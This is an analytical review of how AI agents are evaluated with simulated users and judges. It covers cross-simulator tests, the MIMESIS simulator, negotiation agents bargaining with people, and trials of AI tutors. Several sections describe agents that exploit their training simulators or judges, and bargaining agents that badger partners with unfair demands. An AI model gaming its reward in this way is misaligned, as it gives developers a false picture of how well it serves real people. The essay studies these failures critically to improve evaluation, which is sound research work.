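Few developers can afford to test every version of an agent with 283 participants. Cross-simulator evaluation, which tests an agent with simulators it did not train on, costs much less. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with each simulator, had the judges rate the conversations, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. They also fine-tuned a second simulator, used only for testing, on later WildChat conversations that did not overlap with the first set and were mostly with newer OpenAI models.

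| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on basic role-play | Trained on persona role-play | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-play | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores can only be compared within a row, because some simulators are easier to satisfy than others. With basic role-play users, the assistants trained on the basic and fine-tuned simulators score almost the same, so a developer who tested only on the training simulator would see no reason to prefer one. With the fine-tuned users, their scores differ by almost ten points. The gap between assistants also grew over the conversation with the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed about the same from turn to turn with the seeded role-play user.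 An assistant trained only on cooperative follow-ups did steadily worse as less cooperative ones accumulated.

The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator had the highest score in every row, and Suh and colleagues conclude that testing across simulators can stand in for testing with people. The table supports this for choosing the best of the three assistants that people saw. But testing across simulators would have misled a developer about the assistant trained on basic role-play. It gained 20.0 points over the untrained assistant with its own simulator and 11.9 with the second fine-tuned simulator, which was not used to train it, but people had no detectable preference for it.

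One likely reason for the discrepancy is that this test changed the simulators but kept the judges. The same two judges had supplied the training reward, so anything the assistant had learned about what they score highly would raise its score with any simulator. On WildBench, which used different judges, its gain was small. The judges may not account for the whole discrepancy, because the cross-simulator test covered all kinds of requests and the human study covered only writing. But a developer who replaces the simulated user and keeps the judge hasn't tested whether the gain depends on the judge.

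The second fine-tuned simulator also closely resembles the first, because the researchers built both by the same method from users of the same service, so an assistant trained on the first could be expected to do well with the second. A simulator fine-tuned on people from a different source would be a more demanding test.

### Reward that rises too easily

Cross-simulator tests detect exploitation after training. *LOGIGEN*, which presents a method for generating tasks on which to train agents, found signs of it during training. At a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness in a language model's choice of words, a simulated user says nearly the same thing whenever the same situation recurs. Agents trained with such a simulator gained reward faster but generalized less well. This fits the theory that a predictable partner covers a narrow part of the possible conversations, so the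 agent has less to learn, and some of what it learns is true only of that partner. A steeply rising training curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is improving, and may even be a sign of exploitation.

*Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026) reports the same problem, describing it as a home advantage. After four passes through the training tasks (epochs), each policy did better with the simulator it was trained with. The results come from single training runs, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

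An agent can do better with the simulator it was trained on without exploiting a flaw in that simulator. Suppose one simulator plays customers who leave out details and another plays customers who state everything at once. An agent trained on the first may learn to ask more questions, which wastes the second kind of customer's time. Each agent would then do better with its own simulator, and each would have learned something true about some real people. The advantage is harmful when the behaviour behind it works on no real person, and testing with the two simulators can't show whether that is the case. Suh and colleagues' assistants showed a healthier pattern, because the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator matched or beat the others even with the simulators those others were trained on.

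### Keeping a simulator accurate during training

Even a fine-tuned simulator can be exploited once the assistant writes things that no assistant in the records wrote, a weakness Suh and colleagues list for their own method. Their simulator also tended to repeat its previous message. Whenever it did, they regenerated the message, with more randomness on each attempt.

They suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, so that the simulator's errors have less time to add up. But the assistant is then trained only on the immediate effects of what it writes. A clarifying question usually takes up a turn and helps later, so an assistant trained without the later turns may learn not to ask. The alternative is to have real people talk to the partly trained assistant from time to time and retrain the simulator on their reactions, which brings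 back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate the simulator so that it accepts and rejects an agent's work as real users would. Keeping it calibrated is hard because the conversations change whenever the policy does, so a simulator calibrated at the start of training may be inaccurate by the end.

### Training a simulator to be difficult

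*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in building a simulator specifically as a training partner. The simulator has two versions, with four and nine billion weights. Each first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. It then trained on 2,155 conversations from the ThoughtTrace dataset, in which people had also written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. From these, it learned to write a private thought before each message, which is hidden from the agent it talks to.

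In the last step, the simulator itself went through reinforcement learning on a range of imitation tasks. One of them taught it 13 difficult behaviours, including judging an answer by a standard it never mentioned, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator played a customer with one of these behaviours, and a language model scored the conversation:

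r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

Here e measures whether the behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable moment, n whether the conversation was natural, and c whether the simulator stuck to the facts of the scenario. The program halved the reward if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of showing it. At first, 41% of the larger model's conversations contained such announcements, for example a promise to act like a frustrated customer.

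The weights favour visible difficulty, so a simulator that displayed the behaviour perfectly but ignored the facts of its scenario would still earn 0.9. The mixture also contains a higher share of difficult people than the data it came from. Two thirds of the conversations in this task had an assigned behaviour, but GPT-5.6 found 862 instances of such behaviour in 2,155 ThoughtTrace conversations, so at most 40% of those can have contained one. When the researchers assigned no behaviour, the trained simulators cooperated almost perfectly, so they had not become difficult in general.

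They could still overdo it. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp and is reluctant to share information. A real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then provided them and continued with the exchange. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave their details without hesitation. The smaller MIMESIS model hesitated first, much like the person. The larger one refused to identify itself throughout the excerpt and then asked for a transfer. An agent that follows the shop's rules can't help a customer who refuses to identify themselves, so practising with this simulator would teach the agent little about handling the real customer.

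On average, MIMESIS resembled people. Phan and colleagues scored it on a version of the User-Sim Index without the survey component. The larger model scored 80.2, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 80.4 for Osim-8B, an earlier purpose-built simulator. The clearest advantage of MIMESIS was its lower calibration error, at 0.069 against 0.135 for Osim-8B and 0.188 for GPT-5.5.

### A human success rate from another agent

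The calibration result depends on a human benchmark whose origin is doubtful. Phan and colleagues state that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues report the same figure for an agent running on GPT-5.2, an older model. The other human reference values in *MIMESIS* also match Zhou and colleagues' published values after rounding, including all four behaviour scores and the calibration error between groups of people. Phan and colleagues left out the survey component because they lacked the human answers it requires. They almost certainly reused Zhou and colleagues' human results and attributed them to a different agent.

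Using different agents could seriously distort the comparison. With the GPT-5.5 agent, the leading general-purpose models playing the customer gave success rates between 82.4% and 84.4%. Phan and colleagues compare these rates with the 63.6% that GPT-5.2 achieved with real customers to show how much too easy the simulated customers are. But a newer agent probably also does better with people. If GPT-5.5 succeeded with 73% of real customers, about half of the apparent 20-point excess would come from the agent and the rest from the simulators. A simulator that gave GPT-5.5 a 63.6% success rate would then look perfect but be nearly ten points too hard. The comparison is sound only if the agent in the simulated conversations was also GPT-5.2 and the paper names the wrong model.

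### Eight environments and nine unfamiliar users

The tests of MIMESIS as a training partner don't depend on that figure. Phan and colleagues trained agents with eight billion weights on five interactive environments from Qian and colleagues' *UserRL*, including τ-bench, travel planning and persuasion, and tested them on those five and three more. One agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with the larger MIMESIS model, using the same algorithm. They then paired each agent with nine simulators that neither had trained on, five general-purpose and four purpose-built.

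The agent trained on MIMESIS had the higher overall score with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the agent trained on GPT-5.5. It also did better when GPT-5.6 played the user, by 31.1 to 26.9, even though GPT-5.6, as the successor to GPT-5.5, might have been expected to favour the other agent.

These overall scores are hard to interpret because the environments use different scales and the published averages are not simple means of the eight results. With one of the simulators, the untrained agent's eight scores have a simple mean of 42.5, but the published average is 19.5. Results within a single environment are clearer. In FunctionGym, one of the training environments, the success rate averaged over the nine simulated users was 6.3% after training on GPT-5.5 and 20.5% after training on MIMESIS. On τ-bench, the rates were 14.1% and 15.6%, a difference of two or three tasks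 out of 165, compared with 2.4% for the untrained agent. In customer service, most of the improvement came from training with any simulated user, and the more realistic one added little.

The persuasion results show more clearly that gains may not carry over between simulators. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person being persuaded, which left eight simulated users. With all eight, the agent trained on GPT-5.5 scored lower than it had before training, although persuasion was one of its training tasks. The agent trained on MIMESIS did better than the untrained one with four users, the same with one and worse with three. The GPT-5.5-trained agent's scores could have dropped because it had learned to exploit GPT-5.5's habits, or as a side effect of learning five tasks at once. The comparison leaves out the same agents' scores with GPT-5.5 itself, which would help decide between these explanations.

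Phan and colleagues also used the simulator's private thoughts for training, in a method called Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation. After the agent replies, another language model reads the simulated user's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent, given the note, then estimates how likely each word of the original reply is, and training most strongly reinforces the words that the note made more likely. After training, the agent works without the notes.

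Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1, but it lowered the average success rate on τ-bench from 15.6% to 14.3%, about the same as after training on GPT-5.5. It also makes the agent depend more on the simulator, because the agent now learns from the simulator's invented reasons as well as its replies. If the simulated customer hesitates over privacy for reasons that real customers don't have, the agent will learn from the notes to address those reasons.

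All nine users in these tests were programs, so the results show only that gains carry over from one simulator to others, which is what Phan and colleagues conclude. An agent can improve with several unfamiliar simulators without improving with people, as the assistant trained on basic role-play did. Qian and colleagues tested UserRL with people, but they report no human score for the untrained agent, so their tests don't show whether training improved results with people.

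## Negotiation agents tested against human bargainers

Since 2017, researchers have trained negotiation agents to imitate people, trained them further to win more points, and had people bargain with both versions. These agents are small neural networks, far weaker than current language models, but the games have exact scores and the experiments usually record what each side won.

### Dividing items and haggling over a price

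Most of these studies use a game introduced by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and exchange messages to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole collection. Each player then records the deal. If the records differ, or if the players give up after at least ten turns, both get 0.

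Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, give an example between two programs called Alice and Bob:

| | 2 books | 1 hat | 3 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's value for each item | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's value for each item | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Alice asked for the balls and the hat, and Bob agreed. Alice scored 2 + 6 = 8, while Bob got two books that were worthless to him and scored 0. If Alice had taken the balls and the books instead, she would still have scored 8, and Bob would have scored 7 for the hat. The agreed deal was therefore not Pareto-optimal, meaning that one side could have scored more without the other scoring less.

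In price bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the researchers collected 6,682 such conversations between paid participants, based on real advertisements from the website Craigslist. Both sides see the list price, and the buyer also gets a private target. The seller's score is:

R = (P − M) / (L − M)

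Here P is the agreed price, L is the list price, and M is halfway between the list price and the buyer's target. The buyer's score is the seller's score with the opposite sign, and both sides score −1 if there is no deal. In one conversation about a television, the list price was $275 and the target was $192, so M was $233.50. At the sale price of $225, the seller scored about −0.2 and the buyer about 0.2. The seller also agreed to deliver the television free, which the score does not include.

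### Practising against an imitation of people

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and first trained a network on most of them to write what a person would probably write next. They then made two copies. One stayed fixed and acted as the opponent, while the other bargained with it 4,086 times and was trained to win more points. A word's credit for the result shrank by 5% with each step back from the end of the conversation, so a word 20 steps before the end got about a third as much as the last one.

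This is a form of self-play in which only one side learns. When Lewis and colleagues let both sides learn, the programs' messages drifted away from ordinary language. The score doesn't require good English, and two programs that learn together can end up negotiating in messages that would confuse a person. The researchers therefore kept the opponent fixed and added one round of training to imitate people after every four rounds of training for points.

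Keeping the opponent fixed protects the language but can teach the agent to be stubborn. About 80% of the human negotiations ended in a deal, so Chawla and colleagues argue that a program trained on them learns to agree almost regardless of the terms, as Bob did. Such an opponent rarely walks away, so the learning agent does best by continuing to ask for more, and conceding only lowers its score. When Chawla and colleagues paired two agents trained this way, each kept repeating its demands.

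### How much a win rate depends on the opponent

*Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon, 2015) measured this dependence with agents that traded resources in the board game Settlers of Catan. Each game had four players, so a player no better than the others would win 25% of the time. Each agent played 10,000 games against three opponents that all traded at random, all followed hand-written rules, or all made offers based on records of human games.

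| Trading agent | Wins against random traders | Wins against rule-based traders | Wins against imitators of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.5% | 25.2% | – |
| Imitator of people | 97.3% | 27.4% | – |
| Trained for points against random traders | 98.3% | 49.5% | 39.6% |
| Trained for points against rule-based traders | 98.2% | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| Trained for points against imitators | 98.5% | 50.3% | 41.6% |

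Every agent beats random opponents, so a 98% win rate against them is almost no evidence of skill. Against the stronger opponents, the results of the trained agents and the two simpler ones differed greatly. The choice of training opponent made much less difference, and even an agent that practiced against random traders won nearly half of its games against the rule-based ones. All the players were programs, and the imitators copied people's offers but used rules to answer offers from others. The 40% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the agents would beat people.

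### More points from the imitator, fewer from people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on divisions kept out of training: the imitator, the agent trained for points, an agent that planned ahead, and an agent that combined training for points with planning. To plan a message, an agent wrote ten candidates, simulated five endings to the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average score. The human bargainers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

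| Agent | Points against the imitator | Deals with the imitator | Points against people | People's points | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained for points | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained for points, with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Training for points raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the imitator but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The average counts a failed negotiation as 0, so it equals the share of negotiations that end in a deal times the average points per deal. Against people, the agent that was both trained for points and planned ahead earned 8.0 points per deal, the most of the four agents, but it failed to reach a deal 43% of the time. It would have needed deals in 65% of its negotiations to match the average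 score of the agent that only planned ahead.

Agents that demanded more reached more deals with the imitator but fewer with people, so testing with the imitator gave the wrong direction for the change in deals as well as the wrong size for the gain. Of the six possible pairs of agents, three kept their order when the opponents changed to people and three reversed it, which is no better than chance.

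Lewis and colleagues write that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed imitators in negotiations with people. They earned more points per completed deal (6.4 against 6.2) and trailed people by less (0.7 points against 1.1), but they did not average more points across all negotiations. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with dialogue rollouts was the only one of the four that outscored people, and it did so by lowering their average to 4.2, compared with 6.0 when people bargained with each other.

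### Separating the strategy from the words

He and colleagues dealt with the drift in language by training only the strategy. Simple rules turn the other side's message into a label, such as a counter-offer of $225. A network trained on human conversations chooses the next label, and a search program finds a suitable human-written message and puts in the new price. Training for points changes only the choice of label, so it can't teach the system to write nonsense.

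The researchers tried three rewards, one for a good price, one for an equal result for both sides, and one for a long conversation. Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the systems, and the researchers report that theirs completed the task more often and bargained more like people than earlier methods did. The method solves the language problem but not the problem of an opponent that gives in too easily, because a system that chooses labels instead of sentences can still repeat an unreasonable demand.

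### Selfish agents that win without earning more

In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), Sunder, Vig and colleagues had agents negotiate without language over six contract clauses, each with a private positive or negative value for each side. On each turn, an agent proposed which clauses to include and which to exclude. Agents learned in pairs over 500,000 games. A selfish agent's reward was its own points, while a prosocial agent received its points only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and both sides gained. Training each type with a selfish partner and with a prosocial partner produced four agents.

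The researchers then asked 38 colleagues to play three games against each agent. That would make 114 games per agent, but the published percentages fit totals of 94 to 103. In the table, the highest possible score is 1, and the second column averages each agent's published results against the three other agents.

| Agent | Average against the other agents | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
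|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, trained with a selfish agent | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 73.8% |
| Selfish, trained with a prosocial agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 72.3% |
| Prosocial, trained with a selfish agent | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 92.9% |
| Prosocial, trained with a prosocial agent | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 87.4% |

The selfish agents usually outscored people, as they had outscored the prosocial agents. One of them won 68.5% of the games against people that ended in a deal, but only about half of all its games against them. The selfish agents earned hardly more than the prosocial ones. The gap between the best and worst agents was 0.17 against programs and 0.04 against people. The selfish agents beat people mainly because people did worse against them than against the prosocial agents.

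Sunder and colleagues also trained a fifth agent to choose between the four strategies during a negotiation. It learned to start selfish and become more generous. Against people, it scored 0.57 to their 0.56 and reached a deal in 88.3% of games.

### An opponent that learns to object

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, found that an agent trained for points against a fixed opponent badgered its partner with the same unfair proposal. To address this, their system selects the conversations in which the agent made the moves to which the opponent assigned the lowest probability. An expert program, trained on the full set of human negotiations, continues those conversations from the unlikely move. The opponent trains on the result and learns to refuse or walk away when the agent badgers it. The agents and their opponent were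 initially trained on a deliberately less varied part of the same human data.

The researchers recruited 101 people on Prolific, and each person bargained with every agent in random order. The agents exchanged structured proposals rather than sentences. Both in simulation and with people, the agent with the improved opponent beat its partner by more than an agent that alternated between training for points and imitation, and it reached more efficient deals than the agent trained only for points.

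The agents' level of performance with simulated partners did not hold with people. Every agent, including the expert, scored fewer points on average than its human partners. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people bargain more aggressively than the recorded negotiations imply. Their measure, the agent's points minus the partner's, is also a poor target for training. Both sides get 0 points if there is no deal, which makes the measure 0, so an agent that refused every offer would have ranked above all the agents in the test.

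### Practice against a selfish partner

Chawla and colleagues compared two remedies for stubbornness in one experiment. The first changes the reward, using a formula from economics that subtracts a penalty for unequal results:

R = own points − 0.75 × (difference between the two sides' points)

In the hat example, Alice earns 8 points whether Bob gets 0 or 7. Under a selfish reward, both deals score 8. Under the fair reward, the deal that gives Bob 0 scores 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2, and the deal that gives him 7 scores 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 7.25.

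The second remedy changes the training partner. Chawla and colleagues trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the imitator, then used each as a partner for new selfish and fair agents. They also ended any negotiation that reached 20 messages and gave both sides 0 points, so an agent facing an uncompromising partner had to learn when to concede. About 100 people on Prolific talked to each of the six resulting agents, and each person took part only once.

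| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | People's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner did better than the other two selfish agents on every measure in the table. Its human partners earned about 1.5 points more than theirs did. Its reward didn't include its partners' points, but it had learned that a partner who gets too little won't agree. Chawla and colleagues conclude that this agent is superior to the others. The evidence doesn't support this for the agents' own points, because the differences between the six agents were statistically significant only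 for people's points and failed negotiations.

Tests between programs had agreed with the human tests when the opponents varied. In 388 conversations for each pair of agents, the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner did consistently well. The two other selfish agents took advantage of fair opponents but scored very little against opponents like themselves. Testing only against the imitator would have made the standard selfish agent look successful, because the imitator rarely walked away.

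### Five agents chosen from more than a hundred

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) trained agents for the item-division game without using any human negotiations. They built up a pool of strategies, training each new one to do well against a mixture of the earlier ones. During a game, the finished agent estimates its opponent's private values and searches through possible offers and replies.

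The researchers trained over 100 agents, had them all play each other, and chose five. One had learned by ordinary self-play, and two were the strongest competitors among the searching agents. The other two were a cooperative agent, which produced the highest combined scores, and a fair agent, which produced the most equal results. These two searched for offers with a high product of the two sides' points. In the hat example, the product is 0 for the 8–0 deal and 56 for the 8–7 deal.

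Each of 129 people was supposed to play every agent once and earned $0.10 a point, and 547 games counted. The table compares the points each agent scored against two of the programs with the points it scored against people.

| Agent | Against the self-play agent | Against the cooperative agent | Against people (95% interval) | People's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 7.05 | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 5.86 |
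| Cooperative | 5.63 | 6.67 | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.47 | 6.59 | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 7.39 |
| Competitive 2 | 3.20 | 6.84 | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 6.00 |
| Competitive 1 | 3.75 | 7.19 | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.14 |

A developer who tested only against the cooperative agent would have chosen Competitive 1, which came last with people. Averaging over all five programs works better. It ranks the self-play agent first with 5.77 points and the cooperative agent second with 5.54, the same order as with people, and leaves the other three within 0.02 of one another. The cooperative and fair agents also had the highest combined points for both sides, against both programs and people. The fair agent and its human partners averaged 6.69 points each, close to the 6.93 that people earned with each other.

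Simulation can also underestimate how well an agent does against people. The self-play agent earned 4.85 points against a copy of itself and 6.50 against people. A copy can bias the score downward because it is as aggressive as the agent, while an opponent that imitates people can bias it upward by giving in too easily.

The researchers report deals in 96.2% of games with agents and 99.8% of games between people. These figures exclude games that ran past the two-minute limit, which made up 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of those between people. Counting these as failures would lower the rates to about 82% and 94%. The agents waited around ten seconds before each reply, so the delay, rather than bad offers, probably caused some of the extra timeouts.

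### Which rankings held with people

| Study | Result against programs | Result against people | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Training for points beats imitation, 7.1 to 5.4 | Imitation is ahead, 4.7 to 4.3 | No |
| Lewis and colleagues | Planning beats imitation, 7.3 to 5.4 | Planning is ahead, 5.2 to 4.7 | Yes, with a smaller gain |
| Sunder and colleagues | Selfish agents earn more than prosocial ones | The averages are almost equal | Barely |
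| Kwon and colleagues | A partner that learns to object improves the balance between points and efficient deals | Same result | Yes |
| Chawla and colleagues | The selfish agent trained with the imitator scores well against it | It has the second-lowest score of six agents | No, though the agents' scores don't differ significantly |
| Li, Lanctot and colleagues | The self-play agent earns most and the cooperative agent second most | Same order | Yes, but the intervals overlap |

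Both failures happened because the agent had trained and been scored against an imitator that seldom refused a deal. The successes came mostly from tests against several opponents, or from training against an opponent that could refuse. The planning agent is an exception. It relied on the imitator to predict replies, yet its results with people still improved, perhaps because it reached deals more often than the agents trained for points.

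The samples are large enough to detect differences in how often negotiations fail, but usually too small to rank agents by points. In Chawla and colleagues' study, the selfish agent with the selfish partner scored 0.32 points more than the standard selfish agent. Given how much the scores varied, a study would need about 1,700 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Kwon and colleagues and Li, Lanctot and colleagues learned more from smaller samples by having the same people face every agent, which reduces the effect of differences in bargaining skill. People may learn an agent's weaknesses over repeated games, but this design can't measure that because each person plays each agent only once.

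Payment schemes affect how readily people refuse a bad deal. A participant who earns $0.10 a point loses 20 cents by rejecting 2 points. Kwon and colleagues paid by the hour, so rejecting the same offer cost nothing. Sunder and colleagues tested their agents on coworkers, whom they rewarded for each game in which they outscored the agent. A deal that left the person behind was therefore worth no more than no deal, which probably increased the number of failures with the selfish agents. Chawla and colleagues used a lottery that depended on performance and effort. Their standard selfish agent followed Lewis and colleagues' method but failed to reach a deal in 20% of conversations, compared with 33% in the original study. Payment, longer training and a different group of people may each explain part of that difference.

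### Points won and the partner's satisfaction

Chawla and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with the result and how much they liked the agent, neither of which the agent's score measures. People who had bargained with fair agents gave higher ratings on both questions (p < 0.0001 for each). Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner got the highest ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

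The researchers attribute the higher satisfaction to people's higher scores with fair agents, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The published statistics imply that the agent's reward accounted for about 8% of the variation in satisfaction but less than 1% of the variation in people's points. People may also have reacted to repeated demands or to negotiations that ended without a deal.

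Kwon and colleagues found that how effective an agent seemed did not always match how many points it won. Participants rated the agent with the improved opponent and the one that mixed training with imitation as the most effective and fair, and would most have liked those two to represent them in a similar negotiation. Yet the mixed agent did worse on points relative to its partner than the badgering agent trained only for points. In one conversation, a participant asked the mixed agent for all six items and it agreed, which gave the person 10 points and the agent none.

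Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for points in training, since an agent can raise them by giving everything away. Training on points alone rewards an agent for deals that leave the other side resentful, which matters more when the two will negotiate again. Reporting the agent's points, the counterpart's points, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and the counterpart's ratings together would expose both problems.

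### Language models as negotiators

The language models discussed earlier that were trained on bargaining outcomes, Liu and colleagues' buyer and Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, were scored against simulated counterparts, so their scores don't show whether the pattern in these older studies still holds. A language model starts with fluent English, so it should be less prone than Lewis and colleagues' networks to drift into a private code. But its simulated counterpart is often another language model that tends to be polite, and that politeness could reward excessive demands just as the imitator did.

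Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a seller that at least refused to sell below cost. Testing the buyer's gain would require real sellers to bargain with it before and after training, for money that depends on the price.

### Knowing that the other side is a machine

Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. Sunder and colleagues' participants earned a reward for outscoring the agent, so they presumably knew they were facing one. In Li, Lanctot and colleagues' game, the screens called the opponent "the other player", and delays made the agents' timing look more human. None of these studies varied what people were told about the same agent, so comparing them can't separate the effect of knowing that the opponent is an agent from the effects of differences in the game, the pay and the participants.

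People might accept a poor offer from a machine more readily because they don't take it as an insult, or push harder because a machine has no feelings to hurt. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Beaunay, Jacquet and Baratgin with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Participants reacted strongly to a selfish chatbot's unfair offers, and according to the paper's title, the chatbot "still does not win". People can evidently resent an unfair machine, but this finding doesn't show whether they resent it as much as an unfair person.

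A direct test would randomly tell each person that the same agent was either a human or a program. If the agent trained for points reached a deal in 67% of negotiations when people believed it was human, detecting a rise to 77% when they believed it was a program would take about 310 negotiations in each group. With 100 in each group, as in most of these studies, only a change of about 17 points or more would be likely to show up.

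The answer also affects how developers should build simulators. Lewis and colleagues' imitator, and the agents built on it, learned from records of people bargaining with people. Chawla and colleagues recommend that deployed negotiators disclose that they are machines and what their goals are. If people bargain differently with an agent that discloses these things, even a perfect copy of the recorded bargainers would predict the wrong prices and the wrong number of failed deals.

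## Randomized trials of AI tutors with real students

A tutor has succeeded if the student can later solve problems alone, but even a test that real students take without help doesn't show how much the tutor contributed. Students who choose to use a tutor may be more motivated than those who don't, and most classes improve over a term anyway. In a randomized trial, researchers assign students to tutors at random, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the tutor caused the difference. A simulated score can't establish this because it depends on a program's assumptions about how students learn. A trial also captures behavior the simulator's developer left out, such as students giving up. Its main limit is that it tests only the tutors it includes, usually two.

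### Effect sizes in standard deviations

Exams differ in length and difficulty, so researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, report a trial with high-school students learning the programming language Python in Taipei. One group averaged 31.8 points on the final exam and the other 3.636 points more. The standard deviation was about 23.3 points, so the effect size was:

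3.636 / 23.3 = 0.156 standard deviations

If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the higher-scoring group would outscore about 56% of the other group, compared with 50% if the groups did equally well. A random student from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random student from the other group about 54% of the time.

The effect size depends on how much the students' scores vary. In a selective school where scores had a standard deviation of only 12 points, the same 3.6 points would be an effect size of 0.30. Comparing effect sizes from trials with very different students is therefore risky.

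Detecting small effects also requires large trials. A trial with 35 students in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is at least about 0.67 standard deviations. Chung and colleagues cite a review of ChatGPT studies in which the typical group had 35 to 37 students. Their own trial, with 770 students, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.20 standard deviations.

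### Policies that chose the next exercise

Since the 1960s, researchers have used reinforcement learning to decide what a student should study next. The agent chooses a problem or an activity instead of a message, and the simulated student is usually a statistical model such as knowledge tracing. Developers build the model from past students' answers, find the policy that teaches it fastest, and hope that the policy also teaches real students.

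Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill warned in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) that this procedure can overestimate new teaching policies, because developers often test a policy on the same model they used to derive it. They proposed scoring each policy with several different student models, a form of cross-simulator evaluation, several years before anyone applied it to language models. Suppose a policy derived from model A earns 8 points with model A, 5 with model B and 4 with model C, while an ordinary fixed order earns 6 with all three. A developer who looked only at model A would run an expensive trial of a policy that probably won't help. In two case studies, one on a fractions tutor and one on a concept-learning task, they showed how the method could identify both policies that might fail with students and policies that might work.

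Developers can also estimate a policy's results from records of real students, without a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) used data from a first study to choose a policy for a later experiment. The researchers repeatedly split the students at random into two halves, derived policies from one half and estimated their results on the other. In most splits, a policy that imitated the tutor's recorded decisions had better estimated results than the original tutor. However, this method provides little information about actions that the first tutor rarely took.

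Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* reviewed how successful reinforcement learning had been over 50 years at discovering useful teaching policies. Chung and colleagues started from the studies in that review, searched for newer ones, and listed 31 comparisons that tested adaptive teaching on real learners. The table groups them by what the adaptive system was compared with.

| Comparison group | Comparisons | Adaptive system better | Mixed, or better only for some | No significant difference |
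|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order or random choice | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both a random and an expert's choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Order set by an expert, a rule or the learner | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Existing curriculum | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The adaptive system was clearly better in 14 of the 31 comparisons. Random order is a weak baseline because no teacher would use it. Comparisons with an existing curriculum often test a package of software and teacher training, so they don't isolate the policy. The third row is therefore the best test of the learned order itself. Two of the adaptive system's four wins in that row were for time taken or course completion. Among the eight comparisons that used test scores, the adaptive system did better in two, had mixed results in one and showed no significant difference in five.

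One of the two wins came from a trial with 265 second-grade pupils. The other came from *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, in which Bassen, Balaji and colleagues scheduled activities in real time for a large online course. Chung and colleagues list 1,987 participants, all Amazon employees, in a comparison with learners who chose their own activities.

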